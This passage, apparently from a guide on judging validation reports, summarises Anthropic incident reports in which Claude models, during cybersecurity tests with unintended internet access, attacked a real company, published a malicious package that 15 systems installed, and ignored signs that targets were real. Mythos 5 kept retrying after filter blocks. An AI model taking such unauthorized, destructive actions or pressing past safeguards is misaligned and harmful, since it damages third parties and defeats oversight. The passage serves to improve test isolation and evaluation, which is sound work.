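A closed-loop test carries out the agent's actions, so it can do real damage if it is not properly isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

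Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it before the registry removed it less than an hour later. The July report attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and disregarded evidence that the systems were real.

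These filter-off tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, and isolation was the main protection left. Before the first episode, the tester should confirm from inside the environment that nothing outside can be reached. The prompt should also specify the systems in scope, which none of these prompts did. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

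Checking isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions in that test too.

The incidents also illustrate how tests miss situations. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution. Such runs were rare as well. The July review found six among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing even one would take about 70,000 independent runs. (These were not independent, since four of the six came from the same exercise.)

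Anthropic later replayed the transcripts through Claude Code's filter, which would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of those of an internal research model involved in the third incident. But a replay does not show whether an agent would change course after a block. Despite their similar block rates in replay, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 reacted differently in a small number of closed-loop continuations. Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often kept trying similar actions, which the filter blocked again.

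Testing in a safe simulation sacrifices realism. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show how often these two models would do the same on a system they believed was real. An automated auditor also steered the runs towards harm, so the percentages measure how often it elicited a severely harmful action rather than how often one would occur in deployment.

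### Questions for judging a validation report

- **Which physical conditions did the test hold fixed, and how far can each change before the system fails?** A quadrotor that was safe at its normal weight failed in every episode with 5% more.
- **Does the unsafe event include every limit that matters?** Certified quadrotors broke limits outside the certificate on 12.6% of steps.
- **Can the filter plan the manoeuvres that the task requires?** In the corridor, the robot had to turn first, and no margin made up for a filter that looked one step ahead.
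- **Are failures listed separately for each condition?** Policies that passed a mixed test were still unsafe in up to 16% of the heavier episodes.
- **Which measurements from the real machine support the simulator?** The simulated quadrotors passed at a weight that a single real hover could have shown to be wrong.
- **Which deployment situations could the test not reach, and what other evidence covers them?** Anthropic's earlier tests did not include a task with no permitted solution and mixed signs of realism.
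- **Who checked that the test was isolated before the first episode?** Fifteen real systems installed a malicious package from a test that was supposed to have no internet access.
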